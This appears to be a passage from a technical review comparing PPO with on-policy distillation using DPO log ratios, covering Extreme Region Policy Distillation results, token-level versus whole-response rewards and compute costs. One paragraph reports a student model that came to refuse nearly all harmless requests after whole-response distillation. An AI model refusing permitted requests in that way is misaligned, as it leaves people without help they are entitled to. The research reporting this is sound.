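Gao and colleagues also trained students with PPO on the same DPO log ratios. The version with a reward at every token won 40.0% of its comparisons with ADPA, and the version with the total reward at the end won 27.7%. The difference between the two is further evidence that early rewards help PPO. ADPA's lead over PPO is harder to interpret, because Gao and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$ for ADPA, while the log ratio and the KL penalty have equal weights in the formula for the PPO reward. A larger weight on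 the log ratio might have improved PPO too.

### Extreme Region Policy Distillation

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) use a log ratio to keep the useful part of an aggressive training run. They sample 16 solutions to each of 1,000 math problems and label each solution right or wrong. They first train a copy of the starting model, the teacher, on this fixed batch for dozens of updates, many more than PPO would normally make. They then return to the starting model and train it on the same solutions with PPO's clipped objective. Each token's advantage is the log ratio of the teacher to the starting model, standardized across tokens. This second stage needs no critic and no new responses.

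The teacher learns from checked answers, so these experiments test the use of log ratios but not human preferences or DPO. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems for teachers trained with different losses:

| Loss for the teacher | Qwen3-4B, teacher | Qwen3-4B, student | Nanbeige4-3B, teacher | Nanbeige4-3B, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 68.5 | 68.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
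| GRPO | 69.0 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
| SAPO, with softer clipping | 69.9 | 70.6 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| Cross-entropy on outcomes | 72.9 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Squared error on outcomes | 36.4 | 71.1 | 37.1 | 74.9 |

The student outperforms its teacher in most rows, usually by about a point or less. In the last row, the teacher is far worse than the starting model, but the student still improves, so even a policy this poor can supply a useful token reward. For that teacher, Chen and colleagues replace the starting model in the log ratio with an early checkpoint from the teacher's training, taken while the teacher's performance was falling.

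The student outscored its teacher by more when the teacher had been trained conservatively, with a larger $\beta$. A cross-entropy teacher with $\beta=0.01$ scored 61.0 on one competition, and its student scored 65.1. With $\beta=0.001$, the teacher scored 67.6 and the student no longer outscored it. Similarly, a smaller $\beta$ might have removed much of RTO's lead over its DPO model. The competition was also the validation set used to choose models, so its scores may be somewhat inflated.

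The student passed the cautious teacher only when the log ratio stayed fixed. When Chen and colleagues instead compared the teacher with the current student, which corresponds to $k=1$, the signal faded as the two became similar, and the student stopped improving at about 61. A fixed log ratio keeps pushing in the same direction, as a larger $k$ does. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning beyond Teacher* that values of $k$ above 1 also help in ordinary on-policy distillation. They combined several specialist models into one student, which outperformed all its teachers.

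Distillation also reduced drift from the starting model. After one round on Qwen3-4B, the teacher had gained an average of 5.9 points over three competitions, with a per-token KL divergence of 0.041. The student had gained 3.2 points with a divergence of 0.010. After three rounds, the student had gained 8.5 points with a divergence of 0.037. Repeating the aggressive stage without distillation gained 6.1 points after two rounds, with a divergence of 0.054.

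### Should a token's reward include later tokens?

These distillation methods judge each token by the models' probabilities at that position, while PPO can also credit a token for its effect on later rewards. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the token-level update as biased but less noisy than an update toward the whole-response objective. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that if token rewards and gradients are bounded, the variance of the token-level update grows at most with the square of the response length. By the same reasoning, the bound grows with the fourth power when every token receives the total reward. For 1,000 tokens, the two bounds differ by a factor of a million, although PPO's critic and GAE reduce the actual variance.

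Including later tokens can also reinforce the wrong tokens. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) studies a whole-response objective that sums the log ratios between the teacher and the current student, which is RTO's summarization reward with equal weights. Its updates favor tokens after which the student already agrees with the teacher, even if the teacher would rarely choose those tokens. The paper proves that in a simple task of choosing a path through a tree, this can require a number of updates exponential in the square of the path's length, while token-level distillation needs only slightly more than a linear number.

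They found a similar problem with language models. A Qwen3-8B teacher refused 17.5% of harmless requests, but a smaller student trained on the whole-response objective ended up refusing nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student's predictions for how to continue one quickly match the teacher's, while their predictions have more room to differ in a helpful answer. Token-level distillation moved the student's refusal rate toward the teacher's.

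RTO may not have the same problem, because its $\lambda$ of 0.95 limits the direct weight of later rewards and its chat recipe has a separate final score. Strauss and colleagues also identify cases where looking ahead helps, such as when one of several valid approaches is easier for the student to complete. Sampling with a critic can use that information. It can also include a verifier or a sequence-level score, which the AlignDistil and ADPA losses lack.

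It is less clear whether distillation needs responses from the current student. Off-policy AlignDistil did about as well as the on-policy version. In an ADPA experiment, replacing the student's own responses with preferred responses from the dataset reduced the win rate against standard ADPA to 30.6%. Rejected responses from the dataset worked almost as well as the student's own, with a win rate of 49.1%, so a mismatch between the training text and the student's own text can't fully explain the drop with preferred responses.

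### Cost and equal-compute comparisons

The main saving comes from removing the critic. For eight-billion-parameter models, RTO without a sequence-level reward model needs 288 GB of memory by the earlier estimate, while AlignDistil needs 160 GB. The final training stage takes about 176 billion operations per response token with RTO and 96 billion with on-policy AlignDistil.

But AlignDistil needs a second DPO run to train the reverse model. That run trains on two responses per prompt, which takes about 128 billion operations for each token of an average response, more than the 80 billion that AlignDistil saves. AlignDistil could therefore use more compute in total than RTO when all DPO training is included. Distillation with the ordinary DPO log ratio would keep the saving because it works without the reverse model.

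ADPA can compute its teachers' log ratios once and store them for the 50 most likely tokens at each position, so the large models needn't stay in memory while the student trains. ERPD trained Nanbeige4-3B to a score of 73.3 on one competition in about 20 hours, including sampling and teacher training, while an on-policy run peaked at 68.5 after 21 hours. However, this comparison involved outcome rewards rather than DPO log ratios.

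None of these papers compares distillation with PPO on the same DPO log ratios at equal compute. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) compares distillation with GRPO at equal numbers of training operations. With existing teachers, GRPO was generally more accurate. Distillation was more compute-efficient for combining specialist models, adding 5.2% to the compute used to train specialists in two domains and 8.0% in four. The comparison included neither PPO nor DPO teachers, so it doesn't show whether distillation or PPO makes better use of a DPO log ratio.
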